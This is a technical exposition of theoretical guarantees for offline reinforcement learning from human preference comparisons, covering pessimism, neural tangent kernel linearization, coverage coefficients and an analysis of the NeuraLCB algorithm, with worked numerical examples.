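# Tangent-kernel guarantees for offline reinforcement learning from human preferences

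## Logged comparisons, sequential decisions and the tangent kernel

Reinforcement learning from human preferences trains a system by asking people which of two outputs they prefer. Developers use it when nobody can write down a numerical score for a good answer but most people can tell which of two answers is better. To tune a language model, developers ask people to choose between two replies to a prompt, train a neural network called the reward model to predict those choices, and then train the language model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. In offline learning, the comparisons come from a fixed log that an earlier system produced, and the learner cannot collect more.

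A guarantee in this field is a theorem that, given n records, the learned behaviour falls short of the best available by at most a stated amount, with probability at least 1 − δ. Many such guarantees exist for models that are linear in fixed features. Neural networks are harder to analyse because their features change during training and the training problem is non-convex. The neural tangent kernel avoids both problems by treating the network as a linear model, but this requires the network to be very wide.

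### One decision, and many

In a contextual bandit, a context s is drawn from a fixed distribution ρ, and the learner picks an action a and receives a reward with mean r(s, a). The action does not affect the next context. A policy π is a rule for picking actions. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, treat language model tuning as a contextual bandit, with the prompt as the context and the whole reply as one action, because the labeller ranks replies based only on the current prompt.

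Offline, the learner has n records and did not choose the actions in them. The behaviour policy μ did. It need not be one fixed rule: Nguyen-Tang, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Neural Contextual Bandits*, let its choices depend on earlier records, as they would if a learning algorithm had produced the log. The measure of success is suboptimality, the expected reward of the best policy π* minus that of the learned policy π̂:

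SubOpt(π̂) = E_{s∼ρ} [ r(s, π*(s)) − r(s, π̂(s)) ].

The average runs over every context that ρ can produce, including those that never reached the log.

An episodic Markov decision process is a sequence of H such decisions, where H is called the horizon. At step h, the learner sees a state s_h, takes an action a_h and receives a reward r_h(s_h, a_h) between 0 and 1. The next state is drawn from a distribution that depends on s_h and a_h. The record of one episode is called a trajectory. The value of a policy is its expected total reward over the H steps, so suboptimality can now be as large as H. When H = 1, the process is a contextual bandit.

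Over a longer horizon, a poor first action can lead the learner into states that the log hardly contains. The usual algorithms also work backwards from the last step, using the reward at step h plus the *estimated* value of the next state as the regression target for that step. An error late in the episode therefore affects every earlier estimate.

### Labels that are comparisons

The standard model of a preference label goes back to a 1952 paper by R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry. Given two actions in the same context,

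P(a₁ preferred to a₀) = σ( r(s, a₁) − r(s, a₀) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Two replies with equal rewards are each preferred with probability 50%. If their rewards differ by 1, the higher-reward reply is preferred with probability 73%, and if they differ by 6, with probability 99.75%. Only differences enter the formula, so adding ten to the reward of every reply to a prompt changes no probability, and the absolute level of reward cannot be recovered from any number of comparisons.

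Large differences also become hard to measure. Increasing the gap from 6 to 7 moves the probability from 99.75% to 99.91%, and a labeller would have to judge thousands of pairs to distinguish the two. The derivative of the logistic function, 1/(2 + e^z + e^(−z)), falls from 0.25 at z = 0 to about 0.0025 at z = 6. Its smallest value over the reward differences that can occur is called the link slope, which usually appears in a denominator in bounds for comparison data.

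One fits a reward model by maximising the likelihood of the observed choices. Each comparison adds −log σ(winner's predicted reward minus loser's) to the loss. This cross-entropy term replaces the squared error one would use with numerical rewards.

For whole trajectories Zhu and colleagues keep the formula and change what goes into it. Two trajectories τ₁ and τ₀ start from the same state, and

P(τ₁ preferred to τ₀) = σ( Σ_h r(s_h, a_h) − Σ_h r(s′_h, a′_h) ),

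with the first sum along τ₁ and the second along τ₀. Suppose the step rewards are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5 on one side and 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1 on the other. The totals are 1.5 and 0.5, and the labeller prefers the better trajectory 73% of the time. Any other split of the same totals over the three steps would give the same 73%. One binary answer has to serve for six decisions, and the learner must work out from many such answers which decisions earned the reward.

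### A lower confidence bound in the linear case

Suppose for now that rewards are numbers and linear in known features, r(s, a) = ⟨φ(s, a), w⟩. Ridge regression on the log gives

ŵ = Λ⁻¹ Σ_i φ_i r_i, with Λ = λI + Σ_i φ_i φ_iᵀ,

where φ_i is the feature vector of record i and λ > 0 is a regularization constant. The covariance matrix Λ keeps count of how often the log has looked in each direction of feature space. (With comparisons, the difference between the two actions' features replaces φ_i.)

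The obvious policy takes the action with the highest estimate. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, show how this goes wrong even with one context and separate actions. The sample average of an action that the log contains N times has variance 1/N, so a rarely tried action has a noisy estimate, and a learner that picks the maximum tends to pick noise. Their remedy, pessimism, subtracts a penalty and ranks actions by a lower confidence bound:

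L(s, a) = ⟨φ(s, a), ŵ⟩ − β‖φ(s, a)‖_{Λ⁻¹}, where ‖φ‖_{Λ⁻¹} = (φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ)^(1/2).

If an action has its own coordinate and appears N times, the norm is 1/√(N + λ). The constant β sets the width of the interval, and theorists choose it so that, with high probability, every true reward differs from its estimate by at most the penalty.

A small example illustrates the penalty. It has one context and three actions with features A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8), and the true weights are (0.6, 0). The log contains 99 records of A with average reward 0.6, three records of B with average reward 1.0, and none of C. B's true expected reward is 0, but with noise of standard deviation 1, three records average at least 1.0 about 4% of the time. With λ = 1, Λ is diagonal with entries 100 and 4, so ŵ = (59.4/100, 3/4) = (0.594, 0.75). The example uses β = 2.

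| Action | Records | Estimate | Penalty | Lower bound | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99 | 0.594 | 0.200 | 0.394 | 0.60 |
| B | 3 | 0.750 | 1.000 | −0.250 | 0.00 |
| C | 0 | 0.956 | 0.809 | 0.147 | 0.36 |

The greedy learner picks C, which has no records in the log, because of three lucky draws of another action, and it loses 0.24. The pessimistic learner picks A. Although C is unlogged, its penalty is smaller than B's because part of C points along A's direction, which the log covers well. Linear models generalise in this way, and models that use tangent features will too.

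The proof that pessimism works in a bandit takes one line. Write Γ for the penalty, a* for the best action and â for the one with the highest lower bound, and suppose the intervals hold. Then

r(a*) ≤ L(a*) + 2Γ(a*) ≤ L(â) + 2Γ(a*) ≤ r(â) + 2Γ(a*).

The loss is at most 2Γ(a*), which does not depend on the uncertainty about any other action. The same steps bound the greedy learner's loss by Γ(a*) + Γ(â), where â is the action it chooses and Γ(â) may be very large. In the example, the two bounds are 0.4 and about 1.0. For H steps, Jin and colleagues similarly prove that suboptimality is at most twice the sum of the penalties along the optimal policy's path. The log therefore has to be informative about that path. This requirement is called coverage, and it has several versions.

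### From a network to its tangent

None of this applies directly to a neural network, which has no fixed φ. Zhu and colleagues keep φ fixed by training only the last layer of a pre-trained language model, but they note that in practice the features also change during training.

Let f(x; w) be the output of a network with weights w on input x, which here stands for a context and an action together, and let w₀ be the weights at initialization. Move in a straight line from w₀ to w and expand the output to first order:

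f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + ⟨∇f(x; w₀), w − w₀⟩.

The right-hand side is linear in w. Its features are the tangent features ∇f(x; w₀), the gradient of the output with respect to the weights at w₀, which stay fixed during training. The approximation error is at most half the largest curvature along the line segment from w₀ to w, times ‖w − w₀‖².

The linearization error shrinks as the network gets wider. Consider a network with one hidden layer, f(x; w) = m^(−1/2) Σ_j b_j ψ(⟨w_j, x⟩), with m hidden units, fixed signs b_j = ±1, a smooth activation ψ and ‖x‖ = 1. The squared length of its gradient is the average of ψ′(⟨w_j, x⟩)² over the units, which does not shrink as m grows. The second derivative has no cross terms between units and carries the factor m^(−1/2), so its operator norm is at most c/√m when |ψ″| ≤ c. Moving the weights a total distance of order one can therefore change the output by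 an amount of order one, through small changes to many units, while the linearization error is at most c‖w − w₀‖²/(2√m). With c = 1, a distance of 2 and ten thousand units, the error is at most 0.02.

The neural tangent kernel is the inner product of the tangent features of two inputs:

K(x, x′) = ⟨∇f(x; w₀), ∇f(x′; w₀)⟩.

In the one-layer case, the tangent kernel equals ⟨x, x′⟩ times an average over m random units, which hardly depends on the draw when m is large. The idea dates from *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018). *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) describes the original result: under gradient descent, the kernel converges to a fixed limit as all the layer widths go to infinity, for any bounded training time. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) proved the corresponding statement for the linearized network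 and found close agreement in experiments at practical widths. These results don't establish whether a working reward model stays near its linearization.

Assuming a "wide enough" network helps a proof in several ways, one of which is to make training easier to analyze. Under squared loss and very small gradient steps, the prediction at x changes at the rate −Σ_i K(x, x_i)(f(x_i) − y_i), where y_i is the label of input x_i. With K fixed, this equation is linear, and the training error along each eigenvector of the kernel matrix decays at a rate set by its eigenvalue. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) describes the benefit as turning a non-convex problem into an approximately convex one. The cross-entropy loss for comparisons is also convex in the weights of the linearized model.

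With a wide enough network, it is also unnecessary to assume that the reward is linear in known features. Nguyen-Tang and colleagues assume that the kernel matrix **K** of the logged inputs has smallest eigenvalue λ₀ > 0, which holds, for instance, when no two inputs are parallel. Let G be the matrix whose columns are the tangent features of these inputs, so that **K** = GᵀG, and let **r** be the vector of their true rewards. The displacement w − w₀ = G**K**⁻¹**r** reproduces these rewards exactly and has squared length **r**ᵀ**K**⁻¹**r**. Any reward vector can therefore be fitted, but one that lies along eigenvectors of **K** with small eigenvalues needs a long displacement, and the bounds either grow with that length or require a wider network.

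In theory, the networks must be very wide. Most neural bandit proofs use the ReLU activation max(z, 0), which has no second derivative at zero, and their approximation errors shrink more slowly than 1/√m. *Neural Dueling Bandits* (Verma, Dai and colleagues, 2024) gives an error proportional to m^(−1/6) √(log m) L³ (t/λ)^(4/3) for a network of depth L after t comparisons. Halving the factor m^(−1/6) takes 64 times the width. If we ignore the logarithm, the depth and λ, m must reach about T¹⁴ for the error to fall to 1/T after T comparisons. Such conditions are sufficient for the proof and are not taken as advice on how to build a network. Most theorems include them only as the phrase "m at least polynomial in n".

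### Counting the directions that matter

Once the features are fixed, one can compute Λ from the tangent features and subtract the penalty, as in the linear case. The difficulty is the number of features, d. In the linear decision process of Jin and colleagues, β grows in proportion to dH, and a tangent feature vector has one entry per weight. A network of three layers and width 1,000 on 20-dimensional inputs has about a million weights, by the count that Nguyen-Tang and colleagues use. With ten thousand records, a bound of order √(d/n) would be about 10, even though rewards never exceed 1.

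The kernel matrix offers a better count. For N inputs, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues define the effective dimension as

d̃ = log det(I + **K**/λ) / log(1 + N/λ).

N counts every action available in every logged context, including those the behaviour policy did not choose. The log-determinant is the sum of log(1 + κ_i/λ) over the eigenvalues κ_i of **K**, so a direction with κ_i far below λ adds almost nothing, regardless of how many weights contribute to it.

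Suppose there are three inputs, the first two nearly alike and the third unrelated to both, so that **K** has rows (1, 0.9, 0), (0.9, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Its eigenvalues are 1.9, 1 and 0.1. With λ = 1, the determinant is 2.9 × 2 × 1.1 = 6.38, and d̃ = log 6.38 / log 4 ≈ 1.34. Three identical inputs would give exactly 1, and three mutually orthogonal inputs would give 1.5. Even orthogonal inputs give less than 3 because λ = 1 is as large as each diagonal entry of **K**. At λ = 0.01, d̃ is 2.15 for the original inputs and 2.43 for orthogonal ones.

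Papers define d̃ differently, so their values are not interchangeable. Verma and colleagues leave out the denominator, multiply the kernel by the link slope, and build it from feature differences over all pairs of actions, which they expect to make their d̃ larger than the usual one. Jin and colleagues use half the log-determinant, maximised over all sets of at most n inputs, and call it information gain. If the kernel has finitely many nonzero eigenvalues, the information gain grows with their number times log n. It can grow much faster if the eigenvalues decay more slowly.

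### Four demands at once

People who train reward models on logged preferences would like a guarantee that covers a neural network trained on a fixed log of comparisons, for decisions over many steps. Theorists have handled these conditions a few at a time. Jin and colleagues handle a fixed log and many steps, with a reward at every step and a linear or kernel model. Zhu and colleagues handle logged comparisons, including comparisons between trajectories if the transition probabilities are known, but their reward is linear in fixed features. Nguyen-Tang and colleagues handle a neural network and a fixed log, but for single decisions with numerical rewards. Verma and colleagues handle a neural network and comparisons, but their learner chooses which pairs to show the labeller during training. *When Data Geometry Meets Deep Function* (Li, Zhan and colleagues, 2022) applies tangent-kernel arguments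 to offline learning over many steps, again with a reward at each step. Each condition loosens the error bounds through a different quantity: effective dimension for the network, coverage for the log, the link slope for the comparisons, and powers of H for the steps. The remaining question is how large the guaranteed error is when all four conditions apply together.

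## What the log must cover

A coverage coefficient C measures how well a log represents what a target policy, usually the best one, would do. The simplest coefficients compare probabilities. If C = 5, anything the target policy would do 100 times in n rounds appears in the log at least 20 times on average. The best possible value is 1, and C is infinite if the target policy does something that the behaviour policy never does. Theorists use several coverage coefficients, sometimes under the same name, and their values on a single log can range from 2 to more than 1,000.

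### Density ratios for single decisions

Let μ(a | s) be the probability that the behaviour policy takes action a in context s, and suppose the logged contexts come from ρ. The uniform density ratio is

C_all = max over s and a of 1/μ(a | s).

This is the largest value that π(a | s)/μ(a | s) can take for any policy π, so it is finite only if the behaviour policy tries every action in every context. The single-policy density ratio fixes the target π:

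C_one(π) = max over s and a of π(a | s)/μ(a | s).

*Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓ_p Confidence Sets* (Li, Ma and Srebro, 2022) defines the coverage coefficient for the best policy π* as the largest value of ρ(s)/μ(s, π*(s)) over contexts s. Here ρ is the target distribution of contexts, and μ(s, a) is the joint probability of context s and action a in the log. The definition also allows the log's contexts to come from a distribution other than ρ.

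C_one is never larger than C_all and can be far smaller. In the synthetic experiments of Nguyen-Tang and colleagues, the behaviour policy takes the best of 30 actions at least 90% of the time and each of the others about 1/300 of the time. C_all is therefore about 300, while C_one for the best policy is about 1.1.

Which of the two a learner needs depends on whether it tracks its uncertainty. A pessimistic learner needs only C_one, but a greedy learner needs the other because it may pick any action that happens to look better in the log than it is. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) finds the same difference in language model training. Its bound for pessimistic reward learning depends on the coverage of one comparator policy. Direct preference optimization trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward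 model, and its bound depends on the worst coverage over the whole policy class because the method has no measure of uncertainty.

Nguyen-Tang and colleagues use an "empirical" single-policy ratio in their bound for neural networks:

C_emp = max over records t and actions a of π*(a | s_t)/μ(a | s_t, D_{t−1}),

where D_{t−1} contains the records before t. The maximum runs only over contexts that reached the log, and the behaviour policy may depend on earlier records, though the contexts may not. If the behaviour policy is fixed, C_emp is at most C_one, and it can be smaller because a badly covered context that never came up does not count.

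For an adaptive behaviour policy, C_emp can also be the stricter condition, since it applies to each record separately. Suppose odd-numbered records come from a policy that always takes the best action and even-numbered records from one that never does. Half the records then contain the best action, and a ratio computed from the average behaviour is 2, but C_emp is infinite. C_emp is also infinite for a deterministic bandit algorithm if it ever tries an action other than the best one. A learner that picks at random among K actions with probability ε satisfies the condition, with C_emp at most K/ε.

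### The same ratio over many steps

In a decision process, the log must also contain the states that the target policy reaches. Let d_h^π(s, a) be the probability that policy π is in state s at step h and takes action a there. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, use the standard state–action concentrability

C_sa(π) = max over h, s and a of d_h^π(s, a)/d_h^μ(s, a).

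With H = 1 and the same distribution of contexts, this is C_one. *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2022) instead uses the largest probability that any policy can give to (s, a) as the numerator, which gives the uniform version.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that, for a finite table of states and actions, offline learning is possible if and only if C_sa is finite for the best policy. The number of samples needed grows in proportion to C_sa and to the number of states. If C_sa is infinite, according to the survey, no algorithm is guaranteed to beat the behaviour policy. This limit applies to the worst case, and a learner can still choose the better of two logged actions when the log lacks the best one.

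When values are not stored in a table, coverage alone is not enough. In a bandit, the learner also needs a function class that contains the true reward, a familiar assumption from supervised learning. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that standard coverage and a class that contains the true value function do not guarantee efficient learning over many steps. Most theorems therefore add an assumption such as completeness, which requires that using any function in the class as the value of the next state and working back one step gives a function that is also in the class, at least approximately.

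When a label belongs to a whole trajectory, one can also compare the probabilities of whole trajectories:

C_tr(π) = max over τ of d^π(τ)/d^μ(τ).

The transition probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel in the ratio of trajectory probabilities. If each policy chooses its action based only on the current state, the ratio reduces to the product of π(a_h | s_h)/μ(a_h | s_h) over the H steps.

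Suppose a chain has H steps, with one state per step and two actions, left and right. The behaviour policy chooses each action with equal probability, and the target always goes left. The behaviour policy goes left half the time at each step, so C_sa = 2 for any H. The all-left trajectory has probability 2^(−H) under the behaviour policy and 1 under the target, so C_tr = 2^H, which is 1,024 at H = 10. A log of 10,000 trajectories then contains about 5,000 left moves at each step, but only about ten all-left trajectories. At H = 20, a log of the same size has a 99% chance of containing none. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) proves that such examples exist for any C ≥ 1, with C_sa = C and C_tr = C^H.

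A bound on C_tr always implies the same bound on C_sa, because the probability of being at (s, a) at step h is the sum of the probabilities of the trajectories that pass through it. The converse can fail if the log mixes several policies. For example, over two steps of the chain, half the logged episodes might go left then right and the other half right then left. Each action then makes up half of the log at each step, so C_sa = 2 for the policy that goes left twice. But C_tr is infinite for that policy because no logged trajectory goes left twice.

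### Coverage in feature space

Density ratios give no credit for generalisation. In the earlier three-action log, with 99, 3 and 0 records, the third action's density ratio is infinite, although its penalty was smaller than the second action's. A feature-based coefficient takes the overlap between actions' features into account. Let Σ = (1/n) Σ_i φ_i φ_iᵀ be the average covariance matrix of the logged features. The coverage of a target π is then the norm

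‖ E_{s∼ρ} φ(s, π(s)) ‖_{Σ⁻¹}.

The squares of this norm for the three actions are 1.03, 34 and 22.1. The first two equal the density ratios 102/99 and 102/3 because each of those actions has its own coordinate.

A closely related coefficient is the relative condition number,

C_rel(π) = max over w of E_π[⟨w, φ⟩²] / E_μ[⟨w, φ⟩²].

Here w is a possible error in the estimated reward weights. The log can only rule out errors that show up in the logged features, and C_rel measures how much larger the mean squared effect of an error can be on the target's actions than on the logged ones. A density ratio of at most C implies C_rel ≤ C, since each action's weight under the target is at most C times its weight in the log. The squared norm of the average feature is at most C_rel, because the square of an average never exceeds the average of the squares. The average of the squared norms can be as large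 as d · C_rel, and the bound of Zhou and colleagues includes this extra factor of d under the square root.

Even in two dimensions, averaging the target's features before taking the norm can give a much smaller value than averaging the norms. Suppose two contexts are equally likely, the target's features in them are (1, 1) and (1, −1), and Σ is diagonal with entries 1 and 0.01. Each feature vector has Σ⁻¹ norm √101, or about 10, but their average is (1, 0), which has norm 1. An error in the second weight raises the estimated reward in one context and lowers it equally in the other, so the policy's estimated average value doesn't change. Li, Ma and Srebro get the smaller norm in their bound by being pessimistic about the average value over a known context distribution ρ. Jin and colleagues subtract a penalty in every context and get the larger one, but their guarantee holds for any distribution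 of contexts.

Density ratios can also be misleading when every action has its own coordinate, because they reflect only the worst case. Li, Ma and Srebro describe a problem with S equally likely contexts, in which the best action appears in the log with joint probability 1/S³ for one context and 1/S for each of the others. With S = 100, the density ratio is 10,000, and the bound based on it is about 1,000/√n, ignoring constants and logarithms. Their own bound sums ρ(s)/√μ(s, π*(s)) over the contexts and is about 20/√n, once the log has the several million records needed to include the rare action. The poorly covered context contributes only about half of that sum because it occurs 1% of the time.

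The most demanding feature condition is a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue, λ_min(Σ) ≥ ξ > 0, which Zhou and colleagues call uniform coverage. If every feature vector has length at most 1, it implies C_rel ≤ 1/ξ for every policy. Because the condition concerns feature directions rather than actions, it neither implies a finite uniform density ratio nor follows from one. In the three-action log, the smallest eigenvalue is 3/102, about 0.03, but the uniform ratio is infinite because the third action never appears. Conversely, if a problem has just two actions with identical two-dimensional features, a log split evenly between them has a uniform ratio of 2 and a smallest eigenvalue of zero.

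The eigenvalues of Σ add up to at most 1, so ξ cannot exceed 1/d. Bounds that use ξ therefore depend on d through 1/ξ, even if d does not appear in them. For a network with a million tangent features, 1/ξ is at least a million, and if the log has fewer than a million records, the smallest eigenvalue of its covariance matrix is zero.

The table below gives the coefficients for the chain with H = 10, with a separate coordinate for each action at each step.

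| Condition | Value on the chain | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform density ratio per step | 2 | The same bound on C_sa for every policy |
| State–action ratio C_sa | 2 | The same bound on C_rel at each step |
| Trajectory ratio C_tr | 1,024 | The same bound on C_sa |
| Relative condition number C_rel per step | 2 | The same bound on the squared norm of the average feature |
| Smallest eigenvalue ξ per step | 0.5 | C_rel ≤ 1/ξ for every policy |

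Some coefficients use a general class of models instead of features. Zhan and colleagues measure how well the log covers the transition probabilities by comparing a candidate model's error along the target's path with its error on the log, and taking the largest ratio. The density ratio is an upper bound on this coefficient too. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) makes the same comparison for models of both transitions and rewards, and defines a still weaker condition that averages over the models a Bayesian would consider plausible.

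### Comparisons cover differences

Labels depend only on reward differences, so the matrix Σ for comparison data is the average of x_i x_iᵀ, where x_i is the difference between the features of the two replies in comparison i. Whether a log covers an action therefore depends on these differences rather than on the features of individual replies.

Suppose a prompt has four possible replies and a labeller makes 10,000 comparisons, half between replies 1 and 2 and half between replies 3 and 4. Every reply appears 5,000 times, but adding 5 to the rewards of both reply 3 and reply 4 would not change the probability of any label. The log therefore cannot show whether reply 1 beats reply 3, however clearly it shows that reply 1 beats reply 2 and reply 3 beats reply 4. If each reply has its own coordinate, the difference between replies 1 and 3 has infinite norm.

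A few comparisons between replies 2 and 3 make the norm finite but leave it large. If they are 1% of the log and the other two pairs share the rest equally, the squared norm of the difference between replies 1 and 3 is 1/0.495 + 1/0.01, or about 102. If the labeller had compared replies 1 and 3 directly in 49.5% of cases, it would be about 2. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) warns more generally that guarantees can be weak when the covariance of the comparisons has small eigenvalues, even if the policy that generates the replies gives every reply some probability. Shared features can help. If reward depends only on politeness, for example, and politeness varies within each pair, the comparisons within pairs determine its weight and the learner can rank all four replies.

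Zhu and colleagues show why pessimism matters with a log in which labellers compare actions 1 and 2 many times but actions 2 and 3 only once. A learner that fits rewards by maximum likelihood and picks the action with the highest estimate loses more than 0.1 in expected reward, because the single label can push it towards the wrong action. The error of pessimistic maximum likelihood goes to zero on the same log, because the log covers the best action well enough.

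Since comparisons leave the absolute level of reward unknown, a bound has to measure the target against some baseline. The coverage norm becomes

‖ E_{s∼ρ} [ φ(s, π(s)) − φ(s, π_ref(s)) ] ‖_{Σ⁻¹},

where π_ref is the reference policy. Zhu and colleagues subtract a fixed vector v instead and suggest the most common feature vector in the data. Zhou and colleagues point out that a poor choice, such as v = 0, can ruin the guarantee. In practice one adds λI to Σ, with λ of order 1/n. If the target's features have a component that never appears in a logged difference, only λ contributes in that direction, and the norm grows like √n. This cancels the 1/√n from the statistical error, so the bound does not shrink however long the log is. With a separate coordinate for each reply, v = 0 always causes this problem, because the coordinates of a single reply's features add up to 1 and those of every difference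 add up to 0. Subtracting the features of another reply removes the problematic component.

A suitable reference policy also guarantees a minimum level of performance. Zhan and colleagues' algorithm considers every reward function that fits the comparisons nearly as well as the best one, and picks the policy whose worst-case advantage over the reference is largest. The reference has zero advantage over itself under every reward function, so the chosen policy's worst-case advantage is at least zero. If the true reward function is among those considered, the chosen policy is at least as good as the reference. Zhan and colleagues therefore recommend using, as the reference, the distribution that produced one side of the logged pairs.

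In language model training, "reference policy" also means the model that a penalty keeps the trained model close to. The best policy under such a penalty gives some probability to every reply that the reference model can produce, so single-policy coverage requires more of the log than it would for a deterministic target. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) lets the behaviour policy differ from this reference model, but the behaviour policy must still cover all of the reference model's actions in the states that the best policy visits. For preference pairs, too, the sampling policy determines coverage. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves a worst-case lower bound that depends on coverage for any method that learns from a fixed set of pairs. If another language model wrote the replies, the relevant coverage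 is that model's.

For comparisons of trajectories, Zhan and colleagues combine the reference policy with a general class of reward functions. Let g = r* − r be the error of a candidate reward function r. Their coefficient is

C_r = max over r of E[ g(τ⁰) − g(τ¹) ] / ( E_log[ (g(τ⁰) − g(τ¹))² ] )^(1/2).

In the numerator, τ⁰ comes from the target and τ¹ from the reference, while in the denominator both come from the log. If the reference is the distribution of the second logged trajectory, C_r is at most √C_tr, so C_r² is on the same scale as the density ratios.

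On the chain, C_r depends heavily on which reward functions are possible. Suppose both logged trajectories and the reference come from the coin-tossing policy. If any function of the whole trajectory could be the reward, the worst error affects only the trajectory that goes left throughout, and C_r² = (2^H − 1)/2, or about 512 at H = 10. If the reward is a sum over steps, the worst error has the same size b at every step. Going left throughout then differs from the reference by bH/2 on average, and the mean squared difference between two logged trajectories is b²H/2, so C_r² = H/2, or 5 at H = 10.

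Labellers could also compare two actions in the same state, judging each by the total reward it would lead to if the best policy took over afterwards. For these labels, Zhan and colleagues bound the coverage coefficient by a product of three ratios, one for the states that the best policy visits, one for its action on one side of the pair, and one for a uniformly random action on the other side. On the chain these are 1, 2 and 1, so their product is 2 for any H. But the labeller has to know what the best policy would do next.

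An additive reward does not always make up for poor coverage of trajectories. In the mixed log, half the episodes go left then right and half go right then left. Comparing the two kinds shows only whether going left is worth more at the first step or at the second. If it is worth the same at both steps, every pair is a tie, whether left is better or worse than right. Both actions appear equally often at each step, so C_sa is still 2, but C_r is infinite for the policy that goes left twice.

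## Pessimism in offline neural bandits

With fixed features, a pessimistic learner only needs logged data that covers the policy it is compared against. Nguyen-Tang and colleagues claim the same for a neural network whose features change during training, in a contextual bandit with numerical rewards. Their theorem gives their algorithm, NeuraLCB (neural lower confidence bound), an error of about C√(d̃/n), where C is the coverage coefficient and d̃ is the effective dimension. Most of the proof is sound and reusable, but the step that measures the network's uncertainty has a gap.

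### One pass over the log

Here x_a denotes the input that describes a context together with action a. The network has L layers of width m with ReLU activations, and its output is scaled by √m, so its gradient has length of order √m. NeuraLCB uses the rescaled tangent features g_t(x) = m^(−1/2) ∇f(x; w_t), computed at the current weights w_t, not at initialization. The length of these features does not grow with the width. The initial weights come in mirrored pairs that cancel, so the untrained network outputs zero on every input.

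The algorithm starts with Λ₀ = λI and goes through the log once. At record t, it does three things:

1. It defines a policy π̂_t that picks, in any context, the action with the highest lower bound LCB_t(x_a) = f(x_a; w_{t−1}) − β_{t−1} ‖g_{t−1}(x_a)‖_{Λ_{t−1}⁻¹}.
2. It adds the logged action's features to the covariance matrix, Λ_t = Λ_{t−1} + g gᵀ, with g = g_{t−1}(x_{t,a_t}).
3. It takes one gradient step, of size η_t, on the loss ½(f(x_{t,a_t}; w) − r_t)² + (mλ/2)‖w − w₀‖².

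After the last record, the algorithm picks one of the n policies π̂₁, …, π̂_n uniformly at random and returns it. Each policy π̂_t depends only on the first t − 1 records.

The number of gradient steps equals the number of records. NeuralUCB, an online algorithm from 2020, adds the uncertainty term instead of subtracting it. It trains a new network on all earlier data at every round, so its training computation grows as n².

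### The theorem and its conditions

As before, N is the number of logged contexts times the number of actions. The theorem requires the following conditions, where c is an absolute constant.

| Condition | Exact form |
|---|---|
| Rewards | Mean reward between 0 and 1, plus R-subgaussian noise (tails no heavier than those of a normal variable of scale R) |
| Inputs | Length 1, with the second half of each vector repeating the first |
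| Kernel matrix | Smallest eigenvalue λ₀ > 0 over all N inputs |
| Contexts | Draws from ρ, independent of earlier records |
| Coverage | C_emp, the empirical single-policy ratio, is finite |
| Width | m at least a polynomial in n, L, the number of actions, 1/λ, 1/λ₀ and log(1/δ) |
| Regularization | λ at least 1 and at least a constant times L |
| Penalty weight | β_t = m^(−1/2) √(λ + c²tL) (√(t/λ) + √(N/λ₀)) |
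| Step size | η_t = ι/√t, with ι at most of order 1/(m√λ), up to a logarithm, and smaller still unless m is large enough |

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the log and the initial weights,

E[SubOpt(π̂)] ≤ ( C_emp √(d̃ log(1 + N/λ) + 2) + C_emp + √(2 log((10n + 4)/δ)) ) / √n + 2/n.

The expectation on the left averages over the random choice among the n policies. The theorem assumes no particular form for the reward function and allows an adaptive behaviour policy.

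### Why the parameter count drops out

Because the final policy is chosen at random from the n policies, its expected suboptimality is their average suboptimality. Since π̂_t does not depend on context t, its loss on that context is an unbiased estimate of its true loss over all contexts. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality then shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average true loss exceeds the average loss on the logged contexts by at most √(2 log(1/δ)/n). This argument, called online-to-batch conversion, avoids the need for a bound that holds for every policy the network could represent, which would be useless because the class is so large.

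For a single context, the argument is the same as for linear models. If the confidence intervals hold, π̂_t loses at most twice the penalty of the best action a*, plus linearization errors that shrink as the network gets wider. The proof must therefore bound the average of this penalty, β_{t−1}‖g_{t−1}(x_{t,a*})‖_{Λ_{t−1}⁻¹}, over the log.

The log need not contain a* in context t. But by the definition of C_emp, the best policy takes each action at most C_emp times as often as the behaviour policy, so the average of any nonnegative quantity, such as the norm above, is at most C_emp times larger under the best policy than under the behaviour policy. The logged action is drawn from the behaviour policy, so its norm equals the behaviour policy's average up to random variation. Nguyen-Tang and colleagues bound this variation separately for each record. This leaves an error that does not average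 out, and they rely on a small β to make it negligible. A martingale bound on the whole sum would avoid this.

What remains is the sum of the norms of the logged actions, each measured just before its record enters Λ. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds it by √n times the square root of the sum of the squared norms. Adding a record with features g multiplies the determinant of Λ:

det(Λ + g gᵀ) = det Λ · (1 + ‖g‖²_{Λ⁻¹}).

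The condition on λ keeps each squared norm below 1, where z ≤ 2 log(1 + z). Summing over the records gives

Σ_t ‖g_{t−1}(x_{t,a_t})‖²_{Λ_{t−1}⁻¹} ≤ 2 log( det Λ_n / det λI ).

Suppose that all 100 records in a log have the same feature vector of length 1, and that λ = 1. The squared norms are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/100, which add up to about 5.2. The bound is 2 log 101, or about 9.2. Adding a million weights whose feature entries are zero in every record would not change the determinant ratio, the sum or the bound.

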